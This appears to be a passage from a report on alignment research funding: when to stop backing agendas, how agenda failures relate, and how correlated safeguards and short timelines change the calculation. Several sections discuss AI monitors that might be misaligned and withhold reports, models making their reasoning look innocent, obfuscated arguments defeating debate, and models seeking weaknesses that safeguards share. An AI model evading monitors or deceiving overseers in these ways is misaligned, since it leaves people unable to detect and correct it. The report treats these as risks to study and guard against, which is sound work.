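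Funders have reason to set a stopping time in advance because whoever later decides whether to stop, or supplies the information for that decision, may be biased. A funder who decided perfectly would stop at the right time without one. The researcher in the INSEAD Knowledge summary has "no reliable information regarding how close to completion the project actually is". The people doing the work can offer such information, but they usually want the work to continue.

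By Bayes' rule, an encouraging report should raise a funder's confidence in a project only if the report is more likely when the project works than when it doesn't. If a team would send the same report in either case, the funder should ignore it, however sincere it is. The funder could still grant extensions that depend on a result a failing project would be unlikely to produce. For example, an alignment team might have to show that its method catches hidden faults that an outsider has planted in a model. The funder would need to choose the test before the work begins, because afterwards the team will know which tests it can pass.

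### Several unrelated projects

A funder often knows of several projects from the start. If the projects are unrelated, the funder is like the searcher in Weitzman's 1979 model, who opens boxes and can keep only one of the prizes inside. Doval's *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (2017) restates the rule for such a search.

Weitzman gives every box a reservation value z. This is the size of a prize already in hand that would leave the searcher indifferent between opening the box and stopping. If x is the unknown prize in the box and k is the cost of opening it, z is the number for which

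k = the expected value of (x − z), counting only the cases where x is larger than z.

The searcher opens boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops once the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

In Doval's example, a student has offers from three schools and can learn how good a match each one is by visiting, at a cost of 0.25 per visit. School A will turn out to be worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 3 or nothing, with equal probability. School C has a 5% chance of being worth 10, and is otherwise worth 1.5 or nothing. The reservation value of C is 5, since a 5% chance of gaining 10 − 5 is worth 0.25, the cost of a visit. The same calculation gives 4 for A and 2.5 for B. The student should therefore visit C first, even though it has the lowest average value, and can still turn to A or B if C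 disappoints.

For an agenda that either wins the whole prize v or yields nothing, the reservation value is v − k/q, where q is the chance that it works. Take three agendas and a prize of 100:

| Agenda | Chance that it works | Cost | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10 | 75 |
| Second | 20% | 8 | 60 |
| Third | 10% | 12 | −20 |

If the agendas are unrelated, the funder tries the first, then the second if the first fails, and then stops. The third agenda still has a 10% chance of working, so it is worth 10 but costs 12. If at most one of the three can work, the third agenda's chance after two failures is 10% out of the remaining 40%, or 25%. It is then worth 25, so the funder should pay for it. The starting chances and costs are the same in both cases, so whether to stop depends on how one agenda's failure changes the chances of the others.

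In Weitzman's search model, the searcher must open a box before using it. Doval drops this assumption and finds that a student who may enrol at a school without visiting it stops searching more often. A company willing to rely on an alignment method before testing was finished would have a similar reason to end its search early, at the risk of later finding that the method was worse than it looked.

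### Do researchers quit too late?

Setting a stopping time in advance is most useful if researchers tend to carry on too long. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025) examines decisions to continue or abandon work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organisation that develops the protocols the internet runs on. Anyone can submit a draft protocol. Other engineers comment by email and at meetings, and the organisation publishes the draft if a rough consensus forms behind it. If not, the authors can revise it or let it expire after six months. The archive keeps every version of every draft, so it includes the failures that researchers usually leave unpublished.

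Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino's *Learning When to Quit* (2019), an earlier presentation of the study, covers 16,091 proposals and 57,179 versions from 1996 to 2009. Authors abandoned about three quarters of the proposals and never revised 40% of them.

The researchers fitted a model much like the single project above, with revisions in place of years. A proposal is good with probability p, and a good one wins consensus at each revision with probability b. A bad one never does. After t revisions without consensus, the belief that a proposal is good is

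p(1 − b)^t / [1 − p + p(1 − b)^t].

Authors compare the value of continuing with the cost of another revision. Ganglmair and colleagues chose the values of p, b and the revision costs that best reproduced how often authors revised, abandoned or published at each version. A higher p would make authors keep revising longer before giving up, while a higher b would separate good proposals from bad ones sooner, so the timing of authors' decisions helps to distinguish p from b.

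They estimated that 59% of proposals were good and that a good one had a 17% chance of winning consensus at each revision. On these figures, the probability that a proposal is good falls from 59% to 36% after five unsuccessful revisions and to 18% after ten. Under other modelling assumptions, the estimated share of good proposals ranges from 42% to 59%, and a good proposal's chance of consensus at each revision ranges from 10% to 30%. Learning was about twice as fast for proposals from the organisation's official working groups. It was also faster for more experienced teams and for teams whose drafts drew more emails.

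In Boston University's *When to admit failure*, Timothy Simcoe warns that the optimism many people think research requires "can be very costly". Experienced developers wasted less time on failures because they quit sooner. Simcoe advises acting as though time is scarce and ideas are plentiful. The simulations in the 2019 presentation partly support this, since underconfident engineers did better than overconfident ones, who put more effort into proposals that can never succeed.

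The same estimates imply that about two thirds of good proposals never reached publication, which, if anything, suggests that authors quit too early. The model cannot settle whether they did, because it assumes that authors correctly judge when continuing is worthwhile for themselves. On that assumption, they were right to abandon many good proposals, but other people might still have been better off if they had continued. The 2025 paper compares a subsidy for research with a prize for publication, and finds that the subsidy raises output more but that the better policy depends on how much other people benefit from the work. The benefits of an alignment breakthrough would go mostly to people outside the team that found it, so alignment researchers who considered only their own careers might well give up too soon.

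Internet standards also differ from alignment because a standard succeeds when engineers agree on it. Authors can work towards that agreement by revising the draft to meet objections, but no amount of revision will make a false theory of alignment true.

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people persist for bad reasons. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. After bad results, students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it more money than students who had inherited someone else's choice. The stopping rule for a single project excludes both motives, because it includes the cost of the next period of work but not the money already spent or who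 approved it.

The experiment shows that responsibility for a choice can distort later funding, but its participants were students in a role-play who had no stake in the company and knew little about the research. Evidence from working scientists is thinner. *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project* (Perignat and Fleming, 2022) argues that scientific optimism makes the bias worse and that awareness of the bias can counteract it. Researchers may also have a rational motive for delay. If others take an abandoned project as a sign of low ability, researchers can protect their reputations by keeping a hopeless one going, or by closing it only when many other teams are closing theirs.

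More frequent reviews may not be an adequate substitute for a fixed stopping date, though they might seem gentler. Xiaoyang Long, Javad Nasiry and Yaozhong Wu studied decisions to continue or abandon projects, and the title of Long's *For Project Managers Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions* suggests that adding reviews does not guarantee that managers will quit at the right time. A funder who reviews an agenda every quarter may therefore still need to decide in advance when the money will end.

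### Which search the clock should time

Benkert and Letina charge that the alarm clock is short-sighted. McCardle and colleagues could reply that their clock applies to a single project, and that a researcher who stops work on it looks for another. The clock is also meant for cases where the outsider has good reason to distrust the insider's account, whereas Benkert and Letina's searcher has nobody to persuade.

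A stopping time suits a funder who has backed one agenda, can find others, and relies on grant-holders for news of progress. The objection to a stopping time applies to a funder who is choosing among many agendas, only one of which can work, and who can tell clearly whether each one does. An alignment funder may be in both positions, and could then set a stopping time for each agenda but not for the whole programme.

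The two kinds of search fit together imperfectly, because a project that runs out of time has not been shown to fail. In the first example, the funder's belief in the project had fallen from 30% to 10% when the funder stopped. Suppose that a rival agenda began with a 10% chance and that at most one of the two could work. Proof that the first was a dead end would have raised the rival's chance to 14.3%, but running out of time raises it only to 12.9%. Reaching a time limit therefore gives a funder less reason to move on to expensive agendas than Benkert and Letina's theorem assumes.

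Funders also have to decide what counts as a new agenda. A time limit on Ronald Ross's work with grey mosquitoes would rightly have moved him on to other kinds, but a limit on all his mosquito research might have expired before he reached the kind with dappled wings. If an agenda is defined too broadly, the funder cuts off the search that Benkert and Letina defend, but if grant-holders can define it as they please, a team can rename a failing agenda to get a new time limit. The funder can prevent this by agreeing with the team, before the first payment, which changes of method would count as a new agenda.

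## The case that alignment will not come from one breakthrough

Benkert and Letina's argument for going back to expensive agendas depends on their assumption that at most one agenda can succeed. If agendas are related in some other way, one agenda's failure may leave the others' chances of success unchanged or lower them.

### Two agendas after one failure

Take two agendas, each with a 30% chance of working, and suppose that the first fails. The second agenda's chance is then

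(30% − the chance that both would have worked) / 70%.

The 70% is the chance that the first agenda fails, and the part in brackets is the chance that the first fails and the second works.

Suppose two agendas each have a 30% chance of working, and the first fails. If they are rivals, so that at most one can work, the second's chance rises to 43%. If they are unrelated, there was a 9% chance that both would work, and the second's chance stays at 30%. But both may depend on a shared condition, such as whether the field is tractable at all. If there is a 50% chance that it is, and each agenda then works 60% of the time, each still starts at 30%. But the chance that both work is now 18%, so the first failure cuts the second's chance to 17%. The agendas may also be two parts of one solution and useless apart, in which case the first failure makes the second worthless even if its team does everything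 it promised.

| How the agendas are related | Chance that the second delivers alignment after one failure | Chance that a third does after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 43% | 75% |
| Unrelated | 30% | 30% |
| Dependent on a shared condition | 17% | 8% |
| Parts of one solution | 0% | 0% |

Suppose success is worth 100 and each agenda is worth 30 at the outset, so one that costs 35 is a bad bet. If the agendas are rivals, a single failure makes it a good bet. If they are unrelated, failures don't change its value, and the funder should keep backing agendas that cost less than 30 for as long as there are any. If they share a condition, a second agenda costing 25 is worth funding before the first fails but not afterwards, and a few more failures will end the search, as they do in Wu's model when hard problems may be impossible. If the agendas are parts of one solution, the funder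 should stop after the first failure unless somebody can replace the missing part.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) once described plans that fit the shared condition. It expected to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it either grew enough to branch out or became "more pessimistic about tractability".

A funder may give up the search despite knowing that one of two projects can succeed. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) models two projects of which exactly one can produce successes. A funder who starts with the favourite and sees no success grows more doubtful about it and more hopeful about the other. If research is cheap or the funder is patient, the funder eventually adds the second project without dropping the first, because the lack of success has not ruled it out. If research is expensive and the funder is impatient, the funder backs at most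 one project and gives up after long enough without a success.

### Layers of protection

Google DeepMind plans to rely on several methods that it expects to be incomplete. Its 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues), describes two lines of defence against a misaligned AI system. The first is to train the system well. This includes "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone, for instance when two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. The second assumes that training has failed, so the company would restrict the system's access and monitor what it does.

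The plan has two lines of defense because "in practice there will remain some holes" in the first. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and they doubt that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready by then. They call their plan "a roadmap rather than a solution", and they also recommend investing in slower bets that might provide more safety, including agent foundations, the attempt to build a basic theory of minds that pursue goals.

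Two international reports also favour layered safeguards. One is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which finds a weakness in each of the main technical safeguards. Training on human approval can teach a model to flatter. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail if the model has learned to make that reasoning look innocent. Verification tools can offer higher confidence, but they depend on assumptions and rarely match the performance of ordinary methods. The report concludes that preventing some harms may require several safeguards at once, an approach known as defence in depth.

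*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, starts from the same approach. The previous edition had three areas of research: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new one adds a fourth, preparing society for failures, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. According to the report, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so the obstacle in those cases was adoption rather than a missing discovery.

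This agreement is weaker evidence about alignment than it looks. Both international reports cover criminal misuse and ordinary malfunctions as well as AI systems that resist control. Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to future work, but researchers who think a theory is missing worry mostly about superintelligence.

### The missing theory

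Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that "fundamental changes in how we understand minds are necessary" before anyone can safely build superintelligence. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them. Gillen thinks AI researchers can't, and that they need a theory to predict how a superintelligent system would behave after it has learned for a long time, changed itself and interacted with other systems. The team's first projects are about what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and the foundations of game theory.

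If Gillen is right, a solution needs the theory, though the theory may not be enough by itself, and layers of protection will not make up for its absence. A funder who agreed would expect less of every other agenda, not more, if agent foundations failed.

Resolution, the wider organisation that Gillen's team has joined, takes a different view. Originally called Sequent, it describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". Its founders want principled reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in training will also behave well where nobody can easily control it. They would like an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove such guarantees under simplifying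 assumptions, not for neural networks themselves, and then make actual training match those assumptions as closely as it can.

The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. They hope that partial successes in different areas will fill each other's gaps. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, might help researchers decide when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, could help define that behaviour. But debate is useless if practical training never reaches its safe outcomes, and learning theory might help researchers find out whether it does.

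A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two unrelated agendas each have a 10% chance of complete success, a 40% chance of partial success and a 50% chance of yielding nothing. If only a complete success counts, the chance of solving the problem is 19%. If two partial successes also add up to a solution, it is 35%. In that case, the second agenda has a 50% chance of completing the solution after a partial success in the first, compared with 10% if the first yields nothing.

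In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving said Resolution doesn't need all of its bets to succeed, and that useful insights or obstacles from a single area might justify the whole organisation. His favourite is a combination of scalable oversight (methods such as debate that are meant to keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors), the study of how models learn, and the study of the "personas" that models pick up from human writing.

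Irving would not move all funding to the leading agenda even if time were short. Extra spending on one area brings diminishing returns, so the others should keep some funding. People may still disagree about how much time is left a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model. And researchers who fear losing their jobs to a sudden change of plan are harder to work with. Only the first reason concerns the odds of success, and it would no longer be persuasive if one agenda were far enough ahead of the others.

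Some researchers doubt that any agenda will be finished in time. Gillen thinks that most AI safety work, including work by Gillen's own team, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and puts a higher priority on delaying it. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years and says that the right time to slow down has already passed. Irving hopes that training will draw a model closer to good behaviour if it starts close enough. If developers must instead hit a precise target, Irving says, "we're not going to make it". Neither claims that alignment is impossible in principle. For a funder who shares their fear, every agenda depends on having enough time, and funding efforts to delay superintelligence could be worth more than funding another agenda.

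### Will the evidence carry over?

Much of the disagreement is about whether tests on present systems are a guide to much stronger ones. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities may improve very quickly but will not jump by a large amount in a single step. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems and fix them before the next, and partial solutions can keep pace with AI abilities.

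Irving expects a shift once AI systems surpass their human supervisors. A program trained to beat one weak Go player learns tricks that work on that player and then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model trained by supervisors it has surpassed may learn only to satisfy them. Irving also recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry too, it would write racist poems.

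More capable models may well carry good behaviour over to new tasks better than Sparrow did. Irving accepts this possibility but objects to depending on it. The companies may be right or wrong to trust experiments, so Irving wants people to pursue both approaches. That is sensible advice for the field, but it does not cover what a funder should do after one approach has failed.

### Whether layers fail together

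Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. But if the safeguards share a weakness that makes them all miss the same 5% of dangerous actions, and each still misses 10% overall, then slightly more than 5% get past all three, about 50 times as many. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

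Google DeepMind's two lines of defence could have such a weakness. In the second line, monitors that use little compute pass suspicious cases to more capable ones. Shah and colleagues suggest building the more capable monitors with amplified oversight, the technique the first line uses in training. A flaw in amplified oversight could then produce a misaligned model and also keep the monitors from detecting it. Shah and colleagues recognise a related danger, that AI monitors might be misaligned and choose not to report what they see. Restricting a system's access to the outside world would not fail for that reason, though it makes the system less useful.

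Experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI have already exposed one such flaw. People debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the correct ones. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained an error neither side could find. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks they could defeat any form of scalable oversight once models become more capable than their supervisors, and knows of no good solution.

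There is some evidence on the other side. Researchers in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic divided the errors of advanced models into systematic ones and incoherent ones, which follow no consistent aim. As tasks became harder and the models reasoned for longer, incoherent errors made up more of the total. Incoherent errors are less likely to slip past several safeguards at once. But the study was about models doing tasks, and two monitors could still miss the same cases. A model trying to escape notice would also look for a weakness that the safeguards share.

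Separate pieces of safety evidence can also be wrong for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten research papers by AI agents, each giving some reason to believe that the next model is safe. The papers make a strong case if their evidence is independent, but if all ten assume the same wrong theory of how models behave, the risk is much higher than they suggest, even if no paper makes a mistake of its own. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. Human reviewers also share biases, so adding more reviewers may not solve the problem.

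### Recognising a correct theory

The searcher in the desk puzzle recognizes the letter on sight, but an alignment theory might look right and be wrong. Suppose a proposed theory has a 10% chance of being correct, and reviewers accept 90% of correct theories and 10% of incorrect ones. A theory they accept has a 50% chance of being correct. Passing a second, equally accurate test would raise this to 90% if the test's errors are unrelated to the reviewers', but would leave it at 50% if the errors are the same.

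Resolution's plan provides two tests, mathematics and experiments, and each can catch errors that the other misses. A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system. Resolution's founders accept that even a formal proof about their simplified models would leave doubt that experiments could reduce. They add that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. AI systems that prove theorems quickly would therefore speed up the part of the work that is easiest to check.

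It is harder to verify which assumptions fit reality. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is fairly optimistic about judging experimental alignment work, since people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual work, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. Experiments might help with conceptual work too, and Carlsmith expects automated experimental research to make the rest of alignment research easier to automate.

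Other sciences have accepted wrong theories and recovered. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave it up after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They were wrong for decades without terrible consequences. The most direct test of an alignment theory, giving a powerful system real freedom and seeing what it does, is also the most dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a forum post, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback.

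Irving contrasts this with the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. At one stage AlphaGo seemed superhuman when playing against versions of itself, but it then lost heavily to a person, and its developers fixed it. Developers who are wrong about a system's abilities notice when it performs poorly, but they may not get a second attempt if they are wrong about its alignment.

These difficulties do not favour layers over theory, because somebody must also judge whether layers will hold in untested conditions. A theory's assumptions are written down, so critics know what to attack, while a set of experiments may depend on an assumption that nobody has noticed. Irving has a stake in this comparison as a founder of Resolution. He also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so his view and the paper are not independent evidence.

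### What partial results do to the value of a breakthrough

Partial results can make a later breakthrough less valuable. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20%, and layers of protection reduce it to 5%. A breakthrough that removed all the remaining risk would then reduce it by 5 percentage points instead of 20, so the prize v has fallen by three quarters. A funder who still valued the prize at 20 points would keep searching for too long.

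By the same arithmetic, funders have a reason to continue after a failure even when no agenda's chances have improved. If two unrelated safeguards would each stop 90% of dangerous actions, the second adds only 9 percentage points to the first. If research on the first fails, the second would add the full 90, making it ten times as valuable. Benkert and Letina's model omits this effect because its prize is fixed.

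Partial results can also make a breakthrough more valuable by giving people the means to use it. A theory that specifies how a safe system should behave is of little use without a way to train a system to behave that way. Reliable monitoring might also keep moderately capable systems safe for long enough for researchers to finish the theory, or let them test it more safely. In the example with 20% and 5%, the layers would have to make a timely, usable breakthrough four times as likely for the search to be worth as much as before. A chance that was already 30% could not quadruple, but an increase from 2% to 8% is more plausible.

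If the layers protect only against systems of roughly human ability, they don't reduce the danger from superintelligence, and a breakthrough against that danger is as valuable as before. Funders who disagree about whether present evidence applies to superintelligence will therefore also disagree about how valuable a breakthrough still is.

### Telling the cases apart

A funder can begin by asking why an agenda failed, because the failure is weak evidence against other agendas unless the same problem affects them too. If obfuscated arguments defeated debate, for example, the funder should have less hope for other forms of scalable oversight, but not necessarily for singular learning theory.

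ARC's method gives funders a cheap way to look for shared causes of failure. Its researchers rejected an algorithm if they could think of any plausible story about how it would eventually break down. Before paying for a new agenda, a funder could ask whether the story that ruled out an earlier one would also rule out this one. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate the obstacles it finds, as complexity theorists do. Three of the best-known results in their field are obstacles to settling whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

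Existing safeguards allow a more direct measurement. Suppose testers plant 200 faults in AI models, and each of two detection methods misses 60. If the misses are unrelated, about 18 faults should escape both methods. If nearly 60 do, the methods have the same weakness, and if almost none do, each covers the other's gaps. Testers could also remove one method and see whether the other still works, which it would not if the two were parts of one solution. Repeating the measurement on each new generation of models would show whether the overlap grows with the models' ability, as Irving's argument suggests it might. The results might not hold for research agendas that have produced nothing to test.

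For those agendas, the funder can ask researchers in advance how the failure of one would change their estimates for the others. Suppose a researcher gives each of two agendas a 30% chance of working, but would lower the second to 20% if the first failed. By the formula for two agendas, these estimates imply a 16% chance that both would work, close to the 18% in the example of a shared condition. Someone who thought the agendas were rivals would have to raise the second agenda's chance if the first failed.

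These researchers give strict rivalry the least support of the four relationships. It would make sense if two agendas relied on contradictory claims about AI, for example that a model's early personality survives training and that it disappears. A funder who wants to spend more on the remaining agendas because one has failed should be able to name such a contradiction.

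## Overheads, deadlines and falling research costs

Even if the agendas are rivals, the search may still end, because Benkert and Letina's theorem also rests on assumptions about money and time. In their model, the funder pays only for research, can examine as small a share of the agendas as they like, always has another round, and faces the same prices in every round. The calculations below, which are original to this report, relax these assumptions one at a time. They use the earlier example, with a prior of 0.5, a prize of 100, and costs that start at 10 and rise without limit.

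### The cost of staying open

A funder who keeps a programme open needs staff, a call for proposals and reviewers, however small the round. Suppose this overhead costs 1 per active round. For a funder who treats each round as the last, the first round is worth 23.9 after research costs. If it fails, the second is worth about 1.6, and if that fails too, everything afterwards is worth less than 0.03. Only the first two rounds cover their overhead, so the search ends after two rounds, with 88% of the agendas examined and an 11% chance that one of the unexamined agendas would have worked.

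A forward-looking funder with a discount factor of 0.9 also stops after two rounds. Because there will be only two, this funder examines 62% of the agendas in the first round, compared with 55% without overhead.

If each round has an overhead, however small, the funder should eventually stop searching. The shares examined in all the rounds cannot add up to more than the whole line of agendas, so the total share examined in the remaining rounds must shrink towards zero. A share s of the line is worth at most s × pv/(1 − p), so the combined value of the remaining rounds also shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below the overhead for one more round. Cutting the overhead delays stopping only a little. In the example, cutting it from 1 to 0.01 allows just one more round.

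Suppose the first round's research cost of 16.1 represents the £27 million that the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. Any overhead between about £41,000 and £2.6 million a round would then end the search after the second round. Employing one grant officer for a year probably costs more than the lower figure.

A larger prize doesn't prolong the search much either. If the prize v is 10,000, the first round covers nearly everything, the second is worth about 3 and the third practically nothing, so with an overhead of 1 the search still ends after two rounds.

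Only the overhead that the funder would save by closing the programme counts. A foundation that would keep the same staff to run other grants would save little, so it can afford to continue a small alignment search for longer than an organisation that exists only to run that search.

### Agendas that cannot be divided

Because funders back whole agendas, or at least whole projects, the earlier search of 100 agendas ended after three rounds. A longer list would only delay the end. Even with an endless list, the search must stop if every agenda costs at least some minimum amount.

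To see why, number the agendas and let qₙ be the chance, before the search begins, that agenda n is the right one. All these chances add up to p. Once the earlier agendas have failed, the chance that agenda n works is

qₙ / (1 − q₁ − q₂ − … − qₙ₋₁), which is at most qₙ/(1 − p).

An endless list of chances can have a finite sum only if the chances shrink towards zero. The value of the next agenda therefore shrinks towards zero too, even though the earlier failures raise it, and it eventually falls below the minimum cost and stays there.

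Suppose the first agenda has a 10% chance of working, each later one has 80% of the chance of the one before, and every agenda costs 2. The chances add up to 50%, and the prize is again 100. At their initial chances, only the first eight agendas are worth funding. But each failure raises the chances of the remaining agendas, so if the first eight fail, the ninth becomes worth funding, and then the tenth if the ninth fails too. After ten failures, the eleventh is worth only 1.94, so the funder should stop, even though there is still nearly a 10% chance that one of the remaining agendas would work.

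How long a real search could last therefore depends on how small a useful piece of alignment research can be. The Alignment Project's smallest grant was £50,000, but AI agents have done some projects for much less. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent about $18,000 to have nine agents work on one open problem for a total of 800 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report that running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, the $960 needed to run five agents for 48 hours would pay one person for less than a day, although the agents also need computing time to train the models they experiment on.

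These are the costs of raising a score on a test that people had already chosen. Finding out whether a method such as debate could align a superintelligence would cost far more, and that is the minimum cost that matters here.

When to stop also depends on how much the funder values success. Suppose a funder values it at $10 billion and has a prior of 50%. If each agenda costs $1 million, the funder should continue until every remaining agenda is one that began with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If each costs $100 million, the limit is 1 in 200. A funder would probably run out of serious ideas before reaching the first limit, but could easily reach the second.

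### When time may run out

A breakthrough may come too late to help, for example because somebody has already lost control of a superintelligent system. Suppose each round carries a constant risk h that the search becomes pointless before the next one. A payoff one round later is then worth δ(1 − h) of the same payoff now, instead of δ. Later costs are discounted in the same way, because the funder won't have to pay them if the search has become pointless. The risk therefore has the same effect as a lower discount factor. Since the theorem holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1, the funder should still continue for as long as a breakthrough could help, and the ceiling stays at 89%.

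A known last round is different because the funder cannot examine more agendas afterwards. With only one round, the funder in the example examines the cheapest 80% of the agendas. If they all fail, the next-cheapest agendas would be worth paying to examine, but there is no time left.

| With a discount factor of 0.9 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Most the funder would examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
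| No deadline | 55% | 21% | 8% | 89% |
| 20% risk in each round | 68% | 16% | 4% | 89% |
| 50% risk in each round | 75% | 12% | 2% | 89% |
| Two rounds, then a known end | 61% | 25% | – | 86% |
| One round, then a known end | 80% | – | – | 80% |

In every row, the deadline makes the funder spend earlier. A known end after one round lowers the chance of success only from 44% to 40%, because the funder responds by examining more agendas at once. These figures assume that every agenda can deliver within a round. If a funder has only two years, an agenda that needs five is worth nothing to that funder, whatever it costs.

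Alignment funders don't know which funding round will be their last. The risk they face may also vary from year to year, but the argument against stopping depends only on there being some chance of another round.

### How near the deadline might be

In November 2026, new evidence persuaded several forecasters that they had less time than they had thought. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had studied internal data from Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of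 the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

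Others drew more limited conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Progress in other areas may be slower.

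If a superhuman AI researcher made the search for alignment pointless, Kokotajlo's earlier forecast would imply a risk of about 25% a year, and the newer forecasts would imply roughly 50% over the next year. In the example, a 50% risk in each round means examining three quarters of the agendas immediately, but it gives no reason to stop searching after those agendas fail. A superhuman AI researcher might instead make the search easier by doing the alignment research itself.

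An older model of AI safety spending also recommended spending faster when time is short. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how much of its capital a philanthropic funder should spend each year before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The funder buys safety research and influence over AI developers, and its unspent money grows. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, with no single breakthrough. The first spending achieves little, later spending achieves much more, and the last achieves little again.

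The best rate of spending for the years up to 2030 depended on how hard safety was and when AGI was likely to arrive:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should spend more in almost every case. When safety is hard and AGI is far off, a funder has reason to save, because a small budget achieves little at the bottom of the S-shaped curve. The funder does better to wait until it has enough money to reach the steep part, but there is no time for that when AGI is close.

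Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend heavily. An alarm that let the funder spend a tenth of the money over six months made the outcome 36% better by the model's measure. Surprisingly, it also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. The inputs were guesses made in 2022, and the shortest timeline in their main comparison had AGI arriving in 2030. The model also held the returns on spending constant over time, which is hard to defend now that AI does part of the research.

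### When research gets cheaper

Benkert and Letina's cost curve never changes, but AI may lower the whole curve. Write the cost of agenda j as s/(1 − j), where s is the cost of the cheapest agenda. The ceiling in the example is then

l* = (pv − s)/(pv − ps).

With s at 10, this is the familiar 89%. If AI cuts s to 2, the ceiling rises to 98%.

In a search that has almost reached the old ceiling and is spending practically nothing, the next slice is worth 90. It used to cost 90 but now costs 18. The funder should immediately examine almost another 9% of the agendas, at a cost of 3.2, for an 8% chance of success. This round is worth 4.8 after research costs, which is enough to cover the overhead of 1. A funder who had rightly closed the programme after two rounds should now reopen it.

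Funders who expect costs to fall may also have a reason to pause. Benkert and Letina could rule out pauses only because nothing changes while their funder waits. Leaving other agendas aside, suppose that one agenda works with probability q and costs k now, but will cost k/5 in the next round. Funding it now is worth qv − k, and waiting is worth δ(qv − k/5). Waiting is better when

k/(qv) > (1 − δ)/(1 − δ/5).

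With a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 12%, so a patient funder should postpone any agenda that costs more than 12% of its expected prize. A 50% risk that the search becomes pointless lowers the discount factor to 0.45 and raises the threshold to 60%. Faster AI progress therefore gives funders a reason to wait, because research gets cheaper, but also a reason not to, because the search may become pointless.

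The calculation so far lowers every agenda's cost by the same proportion, but the ceiling depends only on costs close to it. If AI lowered the cost of only the cheapest 80% of agendas, a funder who had already examined them would gain nothing. A funder deciding whether to reopen a search should ask which untried agendas have become cheaper.

### What AI-run research can do so far

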